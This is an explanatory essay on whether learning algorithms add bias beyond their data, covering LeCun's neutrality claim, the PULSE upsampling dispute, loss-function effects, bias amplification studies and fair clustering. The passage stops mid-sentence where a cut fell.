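# Are algorithms neutral? Bias that arises from the learning process itself

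## What does it mean to call an algorithm neutral or biased?

Algorithmic bias is a systematic skew in a computer system's results, usually one that puts some group of people at a disadvantage. A standard example is face-recognition software that makes more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Most of the systems in question are built with machine learning, in which a computer derives a rule from past cases instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Lenders, hospitals, courts and streaming services use such systems, so it matters where the skew comes from.

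Researchers disagree about whether a learning algorithm, the procedure that turns data into a working model, can itself be biased. Some prominent researchers hold that the algorithm is neutral and that only data and people are biased. Others hold that the algorithm adds bias of its own, especially when a system keeps learning from people's responses to what it has shown them. The philosopher Catherine Stinson (2021), in *Algorithms are not neutral*, made that case about recommenders, systems that choose which items to show users by predicting what they will like or click.

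Much of the dispute is verbal, because the two sides often mean different things by "algorithm", "bias" and "neutral". Clarifying these terms shows which claims people disagree about, but it does not end the dispute.

### How a model is trained

Universities increasingly use the records of past students to predict which new ones will do well, and the philosophers Fazelpour and Danks (2021) use this as their running example in *Algorithmic bias*. "Success" could mean first-year grades, the respect of fellow students, or salary after graduation, and the university must first choose a meaning it can measure. It then collects past students' outcomes, along with some facts known when they enrolled, such as school grades. The learning algorithm uses these records to produce a model, which in the simplest case is a formula with adjustable numbers (the parameters). Putting a new student's facts into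 the formula gives a prediction.

To set the parameters, the algorithm needs a measure of how wrong a prediction is. This measure is the loss function, and the algorithm's objective is to keep it low. In the usual arrangement the algorithm looks for the parameters that make the average loss over all *n* past students as small as possible:

average loss = (1/*n*) × [loss(prediction 1, outcome 1) + … + loss(prediction *n*, outcome *n*)]

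The choice of loss function can change the model even when the data stay the same. Take three students with marks of 40, 50 and 90, and a model that must predict one mark for everybody. If the loss is the square of the error, the best prediction is the mean, 60. If the loss is the size of the error, the best prediction is the median, 50. Neither answer is a mistake, but squaring makes large errors count for much more, so the student with 90 pulls the prediction upwards.

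Developers normally hold back some of the records as a test set, to check the model on cases not used to fit it. The university then uses the model, perhaps to offer tutoring to students with low predicted marks. A year or two later, the developers may retrain it on newer records, which partly reflect its earlier predictions because the tutoring has changed who succeeds. If the university also used the model for admissions, the records contain no grades for the applicants it turned away. This is a feedback loop, in which a model's outputs influence what people do and the results become its next training data.

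### What counts as an algorithm

In *Fuck the Algorithm*, Stinson (2022) blames much of the confusion on people using "algorithm" for things of very different sizes. The title comes from a chant British students used in 2020 to protest against a computer procedure that had adjusted their exam grades.

In its narrowest sense, "algorithm" means a piece of mathematics or logic. Stinson remarks that exclusive OR, which is true when exactly one of two statements is true, is not elitist, and "algorithms are biased" sounds silly as a claim about such operations. In its widest sense, the word means a whole computer system in its social setting. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2019 US bill, refers to algorithms in its title, but its text deals with automated decision systems such as face recognition used by police. Hardly anyone denies that such a system can be biased.

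The question of whether algorithms are neutral is worth arguing about when "algorithm" means more than mathematics but less than a whole system with its users and owners. Stinson takes such a meaning from a 1990 glossary of the engineering body IEEE, which defines an algorithm as "a finite set of well-defined rules for the solution of a problem". This is more than mathematics because the rules are for a particular task, and the same rules may be harmless for one task and unfair for another.

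A learning algorithm is an algorithm in this middle sense, and its task is to produce a model from data. Ordinary usage blurs the learning algorithm with the model. Fazelpour and Danks use "algorithm" for the finished model because, they say, discussions of algorithmic bias are nearly always about the model. They are probably right about those discussions, but a model's skew might come from the data, the learning algorithm or both, and testing the model alone will not show which.

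### Kinds of bias

Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, used software to sort the abstracts of 6,520 AI papers on bias into topics. They found conflicting meanings of the term, with some researchers treating bias as a harm to prevent and others as a statistical parameter to tune. Fazelpour and Danks define bias broadly enough to cover most of these uses, as a systematic deviation from some norm or standard. The norm determines what kind of bias it is.

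Inductive bias is the set of assumptions that lets a learner generalise beyond the cases it has seen. Suppose a model has three yes-or-no facts about each student, which makes eight possible combinations, and the data show what happened to students with seven of them. Exactly two rules fit the data, one predicting success for the eighth combination and the other predicting failure. Without some further assumption, such as that students who differ in only one respect tend to fare alike, there is no reason to prefer either rule. Jarrahi and colleagues quote Dietterich and Kong, who made the general point in 1995 that a learner with no bias would have to treat every possible future outcome as equally likely. Every learner that works is biased in this sense, so calling it biased is not a criticism.

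Statistical bias is a systematic gap between an estimate and the true population value. It equals E[estimate] − true value, where E is the average over many repeated samples. Stinson gives the example of a sample of people with an average height of 210 cm, drawn from a population whose average is 170 cm. She counts the 40 cm gap as bias even if it resulted from an unlucky random draw, whereas most statisticians would call that chance error and reserve "bias" for a gap that recurs from sample to sample. The stricter use is better here because it shows that a procedure can be biased even when the sampling is fair. For example, someone might estimate the height of the tallest person in a town by taking the tallest in a random sample of a hundred. Even though the sample is fair, this rule will usually give an estimate that is too low and can never give one that is too high.

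Selection bias is the statistical bias that arises when cases enter the data by a non-random process. If researchers pin the sign-up sheet for a survey near the top of a noticeboard, tall people will be over-represented among the volunteers. Stinson also gives the less obvious example of a dataset that contains everyone the courts have convicted. It is still a skewed sample of the people who commit crimes, because police and judges do not choose at random whom to stop or whom to believe. Whether a dataset suffers from selection bias therefore depends on the question it is used to answer.

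These three notions are technical, and none of them implies that anyone has been wronged. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) criticizes the usual definition of bias, a difference between the truth and an algorithm's result, for leaving out both the harm that errors do and the social conditions that produce them. In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), which much of this literature builds on, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum had already used a separate term, "bias of moral import", for systematic and unfair disadvantage to some people or groups. A systematic error that treats nobody unfairly does not qualify, and neither does a single unfair decision that forms no pattern. In *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems*, Friedman, Brok and colleagues (1996) describe a small case that meets both conditions, a mechanical voting machine that displayed its text well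 above the eye level of shorter voters, who tend to be women and especially elderly women.

Statistical and moral bias can each occur without the other. The badly placed sign-up sheet may spoil a survey without wronging anyone. Fazelpour and Danks illustrate the reverse with an imagined university where systemic racism holds some students back. A model trained on the university's records will predict, perhaps quite accurately, that such students are less likely to succeed. If the university denied them places because of those predictions, it would add to the injustice.

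### Bias that appears only in use

Friedman and Nissenbaum divided morally significant bias into three kinds by origin. Preexisting bias exists before the system does and comes from society or from individuals with a say in the design. Friedman and colleagues mention software that its designers had unknowingly made more suitable for boys and men. Technical bias comes from the way designers solve technical problems. Friedman and Nissenbaum's examples include flawed random-number generators and attempts to express vague human qualities as numbers. Emergent bias arises only once real users use the finished system, usually because knowledge, values or the users themselves have changed. For example, much American educational software of the time took the form of competitive games, which disadvantaged pupils from cultures that prize cooperation over competition.

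The boundaries between the three categories are not firm. Street Bump, a smartphone app, detected jolts during car journeys and reported them so that a city could direct its road repairs. Smartphones were more common in rich neighbourhoods, so more reports came from there. Stinson concludes that it is hard to say which category this falls under, because phone ownership was already unequal, the app depended on one kind of device, and its designers had misjudged who the users would be.

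Emergent bias is nonetheless the category to keep in mind, because a system that learns from its users keeps changing while it is in use. Standard learning theory assumes that the training cases are a random sample. *Evolution and impact of bias in human and machine learning algorithm interaction* points out that this assumption fails once people respond only to items that an algorithm has selected for them. Retraining can then amplify whatever bias has entered. Friedman and Nissenbaum's 1996 scheme does not quite fit this situation, because they had in mind a fixed design in a changing world, whereas a retrained recommender helps to change the world that supplies its data. The resulting bias appears only in use, like emergent bias, but an engineer could trace it to a design decision, as with technical bias.

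### Where a bias sits and who answers for it

On Stinson's analysis, saying that bias comes from "people, data or algorithms" mixes up two questions. The first is at which stage of the work the skew comes in. She lists problem selection, data collection, algorithm design, model building and use, and takes "the algorithm itself" to mean design and model building. The second is who, if anyone, is to blame. Finding a skew in a dataset doesn't settle whether the people who gathered the data behaved badly, and programmers with the best intentions can build a biased model. Politicians who draw electoral districts to weaken some people's votes discriminate on purpose, while the makers of Street Bump did so by accident. Recklessness and negligence fall between these. Recklessness is knowingly creating an unreasonable risk, and negligence is failing to notice a risk that one ought to have noticed.

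People still confuse the question of who is responsible for bias with the question of where it arises. In The Brussels Times' *Is AI racist?* (2026), the computer scientist Hugues Bersini objects to calling AI racist because this absolves software developers, "who are the only ones truly responsible". He may well be right about who should answer for the harm. But that doesn't show that the learning algorithm is free of bias, just as an engineer's liability for a collapsed bridge doesn't show that the bridge was sound. Someone who wants to repair the system needs to know where the bias arises, whoever is to blame.

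### Senses of "neutral"

A person who calls an algorithm neutral may be making any of these claims:

- The algorithm applies the same rule to everyone.
- The algorithm adds no skew that the data lack.
- The algorithm involves no moral or political values.

Applying the same rule to everyone is close to the principle of treating like cases alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* illustrates this with airport screening. Airports scan every passenger's bag, although some passengers are more likely than others to carry something forbidden, and most people think this is fair because it ignores that difference. But the principle gives limited guidance, because people who accept it still disagree about which similarities matter.

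The claim about added skew concerns the difference between an algorithm's input and its output. Fazelpour and Danks observe that nearly all learning algorithms produce models that partly mirror the statistics of their data. An algorithm whose models mirrored those statistics perfectly would be neutral in the sense of adding no skew, even if the data recorded a long injustice and the model reproduced it in full. A defender of neutrality can therefore concede that a model is unjust and still hold that the learning algorithm is neutral.

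The claim about values, which Fazelpour and Danks call the neutrality thesis, is the most ambitious. It holds that artefacts embody no values, so only their use is open to moral judgement. A hammer, for example, is not biased, though someone may use it in a biased way. Fazelpour and Danks reject the thesis, mainly because developers have to pick a measure of success and the algorithm then promotes whatever scores well on it. In the example of the three exam marks, choosing squared error means deciding that one large miss is worse than several small ones. It is less clear whether every decision of that kind should be called moral.

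### Alphabetical order in Toronto

A procedure that does not use ethnicity can still disadvantage an ethnic group. Stinson reports that during the pandemic, school boards in the Toronto area assigned children to online classes for the 2020/21 school year in alphabetical order. There were not enough teachers, and the classes at the end of the alphabet were the last to get one. Children whose surnames began with Z, the great majority of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for school to start.

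The teacher shortage is well documented. The Toronto District School Board's *Virtual Elementary School Update*, a notice to families from late September 2020, put enrolment in its virtual school at over 77,000, up from 60,000 at the start of the month, with about 95 teachers still to hire. It lists home school, grade and gender balance as the board's criteria for forming elementary classes, and mentions surnames only to say that some classmates might share an initial. The evidence for the alphabetical filling and the two-week delay is Stinson's account, which draws on a newspaper report about a board in the area.

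Her figures on surnames make the effect easy to believe. In US census data from 2000, 6.8% of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had a surname beginning with X, Y or Z, against 0.75% of white people. Out of a thousand children from each group, that would put 68 of the former at the back of the queue and seven or eight of the latter. (The proportions in Toronto will differ.)

The procedure was neutral in the sense that it applied one rule to every child, without reference to race, but it still added skew, so it was not neutral in that sense. Although surnames are spread unevenly across ethnic groups, the list of names contained no inequality in schooling. That inequality appeared only when the boards used the order of the names to decide who would be taught first. Cleaning the data could not have solved the problem because the names were correct; as Stinson notes, "fixing"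 this dataset would have meant giving children new surnames. Whether the algorithm was neutral about values depends on what one means by the algorithm. Alphabetical order is not political in itself, but a rule that allocates scarce teaching by surname determines who goes without, even if nobody thought of it that way. Stinson places the boards' failure to foresee the result in a grey area where negligence is hard to judge.

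Whether alphabetical sorting did harm depended on the task. Stinson once supervised an exam in a hall that held the last alphabetical section of a large mathematics course. About 80 students there had Z surnames, and all but one of them were Asian. Alphabetical order had sorted people by race just as thoroughly as in the online classes, but the hall had the same desks and lighting as the others, and no one was disadvantaged.

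The episode shows that equal treatment under a rule is weak evidence that the rule adds no skew, though it cannot show that learning algorithms are biased, because alphabetical order learns nothing from data. Unequal treatment can also reduce skew. If a pollster has reached only half as many young people as she should, she can make the result more accurate by counting each young person's answer twice, even though she is then not applying the same rule to everyone.

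A lottery for the Toronto classes would have applied one rule to every child and, on average, kept no group waiting longer than another. It would still have involved a value judgement, because somebody would have had to decide that, with too few teachers, every child should have an equal chance rather than starting with the children who had the least help at home.

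## Why do some researchers say that only data and people are biased?

Researchers who call learning algorithms neutral usually mean that the algorithms add no skew that isn't already in the data. The best-known advocate of this view is Yann LeCun, who had won the Turing Award and was then chief AI scientist at Facebook. In a 2019 tweet that Stinson sets out to refute, he wrote that people and data are biased but that "learning algorithms themselves are not biased". The tweet introduced a New York Times article arguing that biased people are the harder problem to fix.

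There is a good case for attributing bias only to data and people. Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower the loss, and nothing in that procedure refers to race, sex or class. The same code can learn to tell cats from dogs or to find tumours in scans. If it produces a model that treats people unequally, the obvious places to look for the cause are the data and the people who chose it.

LeCun also argued from history in 2020, in tweets that Andrey Kurenkov collected that year for the online magazine The Gradient. Until about 2013, engineers chose by hand which features of an image or a text a system should use, and their choices were a major cause of bias. Modern neural networks learn features from raw pixels. With the engineers' choices mostly gone, LeCun argued, data remain the primary source of bias.

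### The dispute over PULSE

These tweets were part of an argument about PULSE, a tool from Duke University that turns a blurred picture of a face into a sharp one. On 19 June 2020 a Twitter user posted a version that anyone could run. The next day another user tried it on a pixelated photo of Barack Obama, and it produced a picture of a white man.

LeCun replied to a comment about the dangers of bias in AI by saying that the system made everyone look white because its network had learned from mostly white faces, and that the same system trained on faces from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, answered, "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." She was also angry that leaders of the field kept ignoring scholars who had explained this many times. According to Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges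 on AI Bias* (2020), she had said in a recent talk that people now understood the need for diverse datasets but still overlooked social and structural problems.

Gebru's main point was that better data would not address the social causes of harm. This could be true even if the learning algorithm were neutral. Other researchers in the exchange challenged the algorithm's neutrality. Charles Isbell pointed out that learning algorithms have inductive biases beyond anything in the data, and Yoav Goldberg said that systems often amplify a small bias in their data.

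LeCun then clarified in a thread of 17 tweets that he had been talking about PULSE and had never claimed that systems are biased *only* when data are. He listed five causes of societal bias in machine learning: the data, the features, the architecture of the model, the objective function and how people deploy the system. He still thought that data mattered most. He wrote in a separate reply that choosing one standard kind of model over another would not in itself bias a system towards certain types of people.

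This position is more moderate than the 2019 tweet and hard to reconcile with it. The objective function is part of the learning algorithm in any ordinary sense of the term, because it defines what the algorithm optimises. The two statements are consistent only if LeCun uses "learning algorithm" to mean just the procedure that minimises a given objective.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor objected that LeCun had lectured a Black woman on her own subject and then told her to control her emotions. His defenders thought he was arguing in good faith and that people were misrepresenting him. On 25 June he apologised for the way he had communicated. Gebru replied that this had become the story because it was part of "a pattern of marginalization". A few days later LeCun announced he was leaving Twitter and asked people to stop attacking Gebru.

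### What PULSE's developers found

A blurred picture does not contain enough information to recover the original face. At PULSE's highest setting, each pixel of the input has to become 4,096 pixels of output, and a great many different faces would shrink to the same blur. PULSE looks for one of them among the faces that StyleGAN, an existing image generator, can produce. StyleGAN turns a list of numbers *z* into a face *G(z)*, and PULSE adjusts *z* to make this gap as small as possible:

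gap = distance between shrink(*G(z)*) and the blurred picture

The method therefore returns a face that is consistent with the blurred photo and realistic according to StyleGAN, but it may not resemble the person in the photo.

In their first public comment, preserved in a news report archived by the AI Incident Database, the developers said the bias was "likely inherited from the dataset" behind StyleGAN, though there might be other factors. They then tested several explanations and reported the results in a revised version of their paper, *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020). PULSE searches only a restricted region of possible values of *z*, so they tried moving the region. They also restarted the search from many random points, in case it was missing darker faces that StyleGAN could produce. Neither change made an apparent difference. They also checked how often the search found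 any match. It succeeded for 79.2% of Black faces, 83.4% of white faces and 90.2% of Latino faces, a variation they judged too small to be the main cause.

That left StyleGAN, whose generated faces were 72.6% white, 13.8% Asian and 10.1% Black in an analysis by Salminen and others that Menon and colleagues cite. StyleGAN is a trained model, so its training photos need not be the only source of this skew, although the figures are often taken as support for LeCun. Menon and colleagues say that "mode collapse", a tendency of generators of this type to leave out some of the variety in their data, may have made the dataset's bias worse, but they did not test this.

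### The same code with different data

In *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*, Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024) carried out something close to LeCun's thought experiment about Senegal. They took a dataset of about 87,000 faces, spread roughly evenly over seven racial categories, and drew a subset of about 20,000 from it, more than 80% of them white. They trained five sharpening methods on each set and tested them on 1,400 new faces, 200 from each category. A separate program then judged whether each sharpened face belonged to the same category as the original. The table gives the share of faces that changed category.

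| Method | Trained on mostly white faces | Trained on balanced faces |
|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 65% | 59% |
| pSp (maps the blur directly to a face) | 56% | 37% |
| fair-pSp (pSp adjusted for fairness) | 46% | 30% |
| DDRM (removes noise step by step) | 68% | 36% |
| Posterior Sampling (draws at random from faces that fit) | 33% | 31% |

LeCun was right that the data matter a great deal. Balanced data improved every method's fairness scores, and DDRM went from the least fair of the five to one of the fairest. (Some of the gain may come from having four times as many photos.)

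But the methods also differed widely when they learned from the same photos. On the mostly white set, DDRM changed the race of about twice as many faces as Posterior Sampling did. PULSE's results are especially hard to reconcile with the view that balanced data produce balanced results. Laszkiewicz and colleagues gave it pictures too blurred to hold any information about race. After training on mostly white faces, it turned nearly all of them into white people. After training on balanced faces, its results were still skewed, with no white people and almost everyone Southeast Asian or Latino.

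Training the same code on different data measures the effect of the data, but it can't show that the code has no effect, because the code never changes.

### What happens with unlimited data

A more theoretical argument explains why the choice of algorithm ought to stop mattering. Suppose that the training records are a random sample from the population. As the sample grows, the average loss on the records approaches the average loss over the whole population. If the model is flexible enough, and the algorithm succeeds in finding the best parameters, its predictions approach the best possible ones. With squared error as the loss, the best prediction for people with record *x* is

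best prediction(*x*) = E[outcome | *x*]

which is the average outcome among everyone with that record. If 60% of students with certain school grades go on to pass, the prediction for such students approaches 0.6, whether the university uses a neural network or some quite different method. The learner's inductive bias matters at the start, when data are few, and then fades.

This is the best argument for neutrality, but it holds only under demanding conditions. The records must be a random sample, which they are not when a system learns from responses to its own recommendations. There must also be enough records for every group. Suppose 9,600 of 10,000 student records come from a majority and 400 from a minority, and about half of each group passed. The standard error of a group's estimated pass rate, which measures how far off the estimate typically is by chance, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*), where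 *n* is the number of records for that group. This is about half a percentage point for the majority and two and a half points for the minority. The less precise the estimates from the data are, the more the learner has to rely on its assumptions, for example that minority students resemble the rest.

The objective matters too. Menon and colleagues prove that a sharpening method trained to minimise squared error will tend, even with unlimited data, towards a pixel-by-pixel average of all the faces that fit the blurred image. Suppose that 80 out of every 100 such faces have a brightness of 0.8 at some point on the cheek, and the other 20 have a brightness of 0.3. Minimising squared error gives 0.7 every time, a shade that none of these people has. Minimising absolute error gives the median, 0.8, so the darker shade never appears in the output. Drawing one of the fitting faces at random reproduces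 the true distribution, giving 0.8 in 80% of cases and 0.3 in 20%.

El Mahdi El Mhamdi made a similar point during the Twitter dispute. He predicted that squared error would make almost everyone look white and that absolute error might let more people look Black. Absolute error is worse for the minority in this example, so he may have had the direction wrong, but he was right that the choice of loss can change who appears in the output.

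The argument does show that with a representative sample, a flexible model and an objective best met by learning the true pattern, the bias added by the learner itself shrinks towards zero. How often real systems meet those conditions is an empirical question. Even when they do, the pattern the model learns may itself result from injustice.

### Repairing the data

The practical argument for blaming data is that better data have helped. The usual example is *Gender Shades* (2018), an audit in which Gebru herself and Joy Buolamwini tested three companies' programs for guessing a person's sex from a photo. The error rates for darker-skinned women were 34.7% for IBM, 34.5% for the Chinese company Face++ and 20.8% for Microsoft. No company's program was wrong about more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test after the companies updated their products,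 and reported in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) that the rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to 17.0% for IBM, 4.1% for Face++ and 1.5% for Microsoft. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit did not cover, had rates of 31.4% and 22.5%, so the improvement was probably not just general progress in the industry.

Better data were very likely part of the reason, but these figures do not isolate their effect. Microsoft, for instance, said it had both expanded its training data and improved the classifier.

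The gaps have lasted longer in face recognition, a different task in which software decides whether two photos show the same person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests commercial products, found in a large 2019 study that rates of false positives, in which the software matches photos of two different people, often differed between groups by a factor of 10 and sometimes by more than 100. Some algorithms developed in Asia had no such dramatic gap between Asian and white faces, which NIST took as an encouraging sign that more diverse training data might help.

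NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page that summarises its later tests, explains how such a gap can arise. The software gives each pair of photos a similarity score and reports a match if the score is above a cutoff. If photos of two different people tend to score higher in one group than in another, a single cutoff produces more false matches in that group. NIST names under-representation in the training data as one possible cause of the higher scores.

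Recent official figures still show large gaps. In December 2025 the British government published a test of the software that police used to search their national database. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* gives the false positive rates as 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women. These figures come from an old version of the software at a lower setting. Its maker told Biometric Update that later upgrades had significantly reduced the bias, and the Home Office said it had bought a different algorithm with no statistically significant bias. In the United States, Singal (2026) reported in September that gaps between groups remained in NIST's newest results, in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*.

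The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) says that rebalancing the training data can reduce the bias, but that the datasets are too large for anyone to control fully and other causes are harder to deal with. Some of these causes lie outside training. For example, a camera that underexposes dark skin will make the software miss true matches.

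Even if better data removed a bias completely, that would not prove that the data were its only cause, just as glasses can correct poor sight although the fault is in the eye. It is also not always clear what counts as repairing the data. LeCun recommended showing a network equal numbers of examples from each category during training, and another researcher, Alex Rubinsteyn, replied that this was an algorithmic choice too. He had a point. Showing each photo of a rare group three times sounds like a change to the data, and keeping one copy and multiplying its loss by three sounds like a change to the algorithm, but both have the same effect on the average loss, apart from a constant factor.

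People who blame only the data for bias will look for remedies only in the data. Hooker (2021) argues in *Moving Beyond “Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem”* that changing a model's design can reduce harm with less effort than collecting comprehensive data.

### Changing only the learning rule

To find out whether a learning algorithm adds skew, researchers have to reverse LeCun's thought experiment by changing only the learning rule and keeping the data, the designers' intentions and the users' tastes fixed. If the skew changes, the data alone cannot explain it. The learning rule here includes the objective and any weights on the examples, so counting a rare group's photos three times changes the rule, while photographing more people changes the data.

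The comparison by Laszkiewicz and colleagues comes close to this test, and the skew did change. The change is hard to interpret, because the five methods differ in several ways at once and the settings may have suited some better than others. An unchanged skew would also be hard to interpret. Every model comes from some learning rule, so there is no neutral baseline, and two rules that give the same skew may share a bias.

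One might object that people choose the learning rule, so any bias it adds is theirs. During the dispute, Ricardo Prada suggested that the bias was largely "in the researchers, not in the tools". David Ha, a researcher at Google, described a subtler human influence, saying that if researchers keep judging new methods by their scores on biased data, they will end up keeping methods whose assumptions suit such data.

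Both may be right about who is responsible, but where the skew arises is a separate question. People also choose what data to collect, so if human choice ruled out the algorithm as a source of bias, it would also rule out the data. Two equally well-meaning teams with the same photos could choose different learning rules, perhaps because one runs faster, and end up with models that work poorly for different people.

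## Can training add bias when the data are sound and stay fixed?

Suppose a program has to label the cook in each photograph as a man or a woman. In its training photographs, 67% of the cooks are women. Assume that this is also the true share among cooks and that the photographs give no other clue. The program is most accurate if it always answers "woman", which is right 67% of the time. Answering "woman" for a random 67% of the photographs would be right only about 56% of the time (0.67 × 0.67 + 0.33 × 0.33). The most accurate program therefore labels every cook a woman when only 67% are, although the data are correct and no user feedback has changed them.

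This is a case of bias amplification, in which a model's output is more skewed than its training data. Whether it happens here depends on the loss function, as it did with the three exam marks. If 1 stands for a woman and 0 for a man, and the program gives a single number for all the photographs, minimizing squared error gives the mean, 0.67, which matches the share of women in the photographs. Minimizing absolute error gives the median, 1.

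More data would not help, because a program that must choose "man" or "woman" and is penalized for every mistake will keep answering "woman" however precisely it knows the share of women. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) shows that this can happen even when one answer is barely more common than the other. If the features separate the two classes poorly, even the best possible classifier may give the same answer nearly every time. For example, if 52% of cooks were women and the background of a picture could raise or lower that probability by only one percentage point, "woman" would be the better guess for every picture.

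In many systems, the skew comes in after learning, when somebody rounds a probability of 0.67 up to a definite "woman". A model that outputs 0.67 has added no skew. But if training minimises the number of wrong labels, the rounding is part of what the algorithm optimises.

### Two clinics on one road

Averages can also favour a majority in tasks that don't involve yes-or-no decisions. K-means is a standard method for sorting data points into *k* clusters, each with a centre. It starts with *k* centres in random places, assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The aim is to minimise the average squared distance between points and their centres. *Socially Fair k-Means Clustering* (Ghadiri, Samadi and Vempala, 2020) showed that minimising this average can serve a small group badly.

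Imagine a road with 100 homes and enough money for two clinics. A large group has 45 homes at kilometre 0 and 45 at kilometre 10. A small group has 10 homes at kilometre 14. The standard method puts one clinic at 0 and the other at the average position of the remaining 55 homes:

(45 × 10 + 10 × 14) / 55 ≈ 10.7

Ghadiri and colleagues propose a different objective, which is to minimise the average cost of whichever group is worse off. If the second clinic stands at *c*, the averages are

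large group: (*c* − 10)² / 2

small group: (14 − *c*)²

The large group's average is divided by 2 because half its homes are right beside the first clinic. Moving the second clinic up the road raises the large group's average and lowers the small group's, so the higher of the two is lowest when they are equal. They are equal at about 12.3.

| Objective | Second clinic | Average squared distance, large group | Average squared distance, small group | Total |
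|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.7 km | 0.26 | 10.7 | 131 |
| Help the worse-off group | 12.3 km | 2.7 | 2.7 | 275 |

The small group's journey falls from 3.3 km to 1.7 km, but the journey for 45 households at kilometre 10 rises from 0.7 km to 2.3 km, and the total more than doubles. A planner who cared only about the total would be right to choose the standard method. But the addresses are correct in both rows, and the gap between the groups in the first row comes from combining all households into one total.

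The gaps also appear in real records. When Ghadiri and colleagues ran the standard method on Adult, a widely used set of census records, its clusters fitted women up to 15% worse than men. The average error for Asian and Pacific Islander people was up to four times that for white people. The clusters therefore describe some groups less well than others, and whether this hurts anyone depends on how an organisation uses them. Ghadiri and colleagues mention police forces that use the method to divide up areas for patrols.

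### Cooks in real photographs

The figure of 67% comes from a real dataset. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained a model on imSitu, a collection of photographs with labels for the activity shown and for who is doing it. They measured the bias of an activity towards women as

bias = pictures with a woman / (pictures with a woman + pictures with a man)

and defined amplification as the bias in the model's labels for new photographs minus the bias in the training set. For cooking, this was 0.84 − 0.67 = 0.17. The share did not rise all the way to 100%, presumably because real photographs do contain clues about a person's sex.

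Cooking was an unusually bad case. Amplification averaged 5.0 percentage points across 212 activities and 3.6 in a second dataset, which covered objects. It tended to be greater for activities that were already lopsided, averaging 7.2 points where one sex made up more than 70% of the training pictures. For "tuning", the share of men rose from 88% in the training pictures to 100% in the model's predictions. Yet fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification.

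*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) identifies faults in this measure. It does not account for one group being more common overall, and it combines different kinds of amplification. A model may predict a person's sex from the presence of a stove, or predict that someone is cooking because she is a woman. These problems need different fixes, so the paper introduces a measure that separates them.

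### When models amplify

Real photographs of men and women differ in many ways, which makes it hard to tell why a model amplifies bias. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues therefore created artificial groups in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022). They took standard collections of small images, such as pictures of clothes or animals, and randomly divided the categories into two classes for a neural network to learn to tell apart. In a typical experiment, they then inverted 20% of the images in the first class and 80% of those in the second, as in a photographic negative.

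Inversion has nothing to do with what an image shows, but in this dataset it predicts the class well. A network that used only inversion would be right 80% of the time. It would also put every inverted image in the second class, although only 80% of them belong there. Hall and colleagues could set the strength of this correlation, change the network or the training, and measure how much skew the network added.

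When inversion was unrelated to class, there was no correlation for the networks to amplify. When the two were partly correlated, the networks consistently amplified the correlation. Small networks amplified it strongly, medium-sized ones less, and large ones somewhat more than the medium-sized ones. Hall and colleagues suggest that a small network has to rely on whatever is easiest to detect, which here is the inversion, while a large one can detect both the inversion and the object, and uses the inversion to increase the confidence of its predictions.

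Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They swapped the roles, so that the network had to detect whether an image was inverted and the object in it defined the group. Early in training, the networks now dampened the correlation. In a further test, they blended two images into one, with the first determining the class and the second the group. The networks dampened the bias when the group image was faint, and began to amplify it as the group image became more visible than the class image. Amplification therefore seems to occur mainly when a person's group is easier to recognise than what the model is supposed to predict. This could well be the case for a system that guesses someone's occupation from a portrait.

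The results partly support both sides of the dispute. A network can amplify a correlation only if it is already in the data, and beyond a certain point, adding more training images reduced the amplification. But on the same images, the amount of amplification varied with network size and with how strongly training penalised large parameters. The penalty that gave the least amplification was nearly three times as strong as the one that gave the best accuracy, so a developer who tuned this setting for accuracy alone would unknowingly accept some extra amplification. These experiments all used images with two classes and two artificial groups, and Hall and colleagues say that recommendation and language need separate study.

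### Common patterns come first

Hall and colleagues also tracked bias amplification throughout training. It was strongest at the beginning, declined as the networks became more accurate, and rose slightly near the end. Accuracy rose almost at once on images that fitted the correlation, but it began very low and climbed slowly on images that went against it.

Gradient descent, the usual training method, helps explain this. At each step it adjusts the parameters in the direction that lowers the average loss fastest. A pattern that helps with most examples has the largest effect on the average, so the network tends to learn it first.

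*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) works this out for a simplified model. Each example carries a core signal, which always points to the right answer, and a spurious one, which points to the right answer only in a share α of the examples. Those examples are the majority, and in the minority the two signals conflict. If *c* and *s* are the strengths of the core and the spurious signal, the model's first movement towards the right answer has the speed

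majority: ½ [*c* + *s*(2α − 1)]

minority: ½ [*c* − *s*(2α − 1)]

If the majority is 90% of the data and the spurious signal is twice as strong as the core one, the speeds are 1.3*c* for the majority and −0.3*c* for the minority. The negative speed means that training at first makes the model worse than chance on minority examples. Progress on the majority then slows as the model gets those examples right, and under some conditions progress on the minority speeds up, which fits the curves that Hall and colleagues recorded.

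The formula combines the effects of the data and the algorithm. If the spurious signal were correct in only half of the examples, 2α − 1 would be zero and both groups would start at the same speed. With a 90% majority, the minority starts in the wrong direction only if the spurious signal is more than 1.25 times as strong as the core one. Part of that strength comes from the pictures, but a network's design also affects which signals it picks up easily.

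A gap between groups can widen even without a spurious signal or a minority. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, compare two ways of using data on two groups, which are to train a separate model for each group or to train one model on everybody. They define amplification as a ratio:

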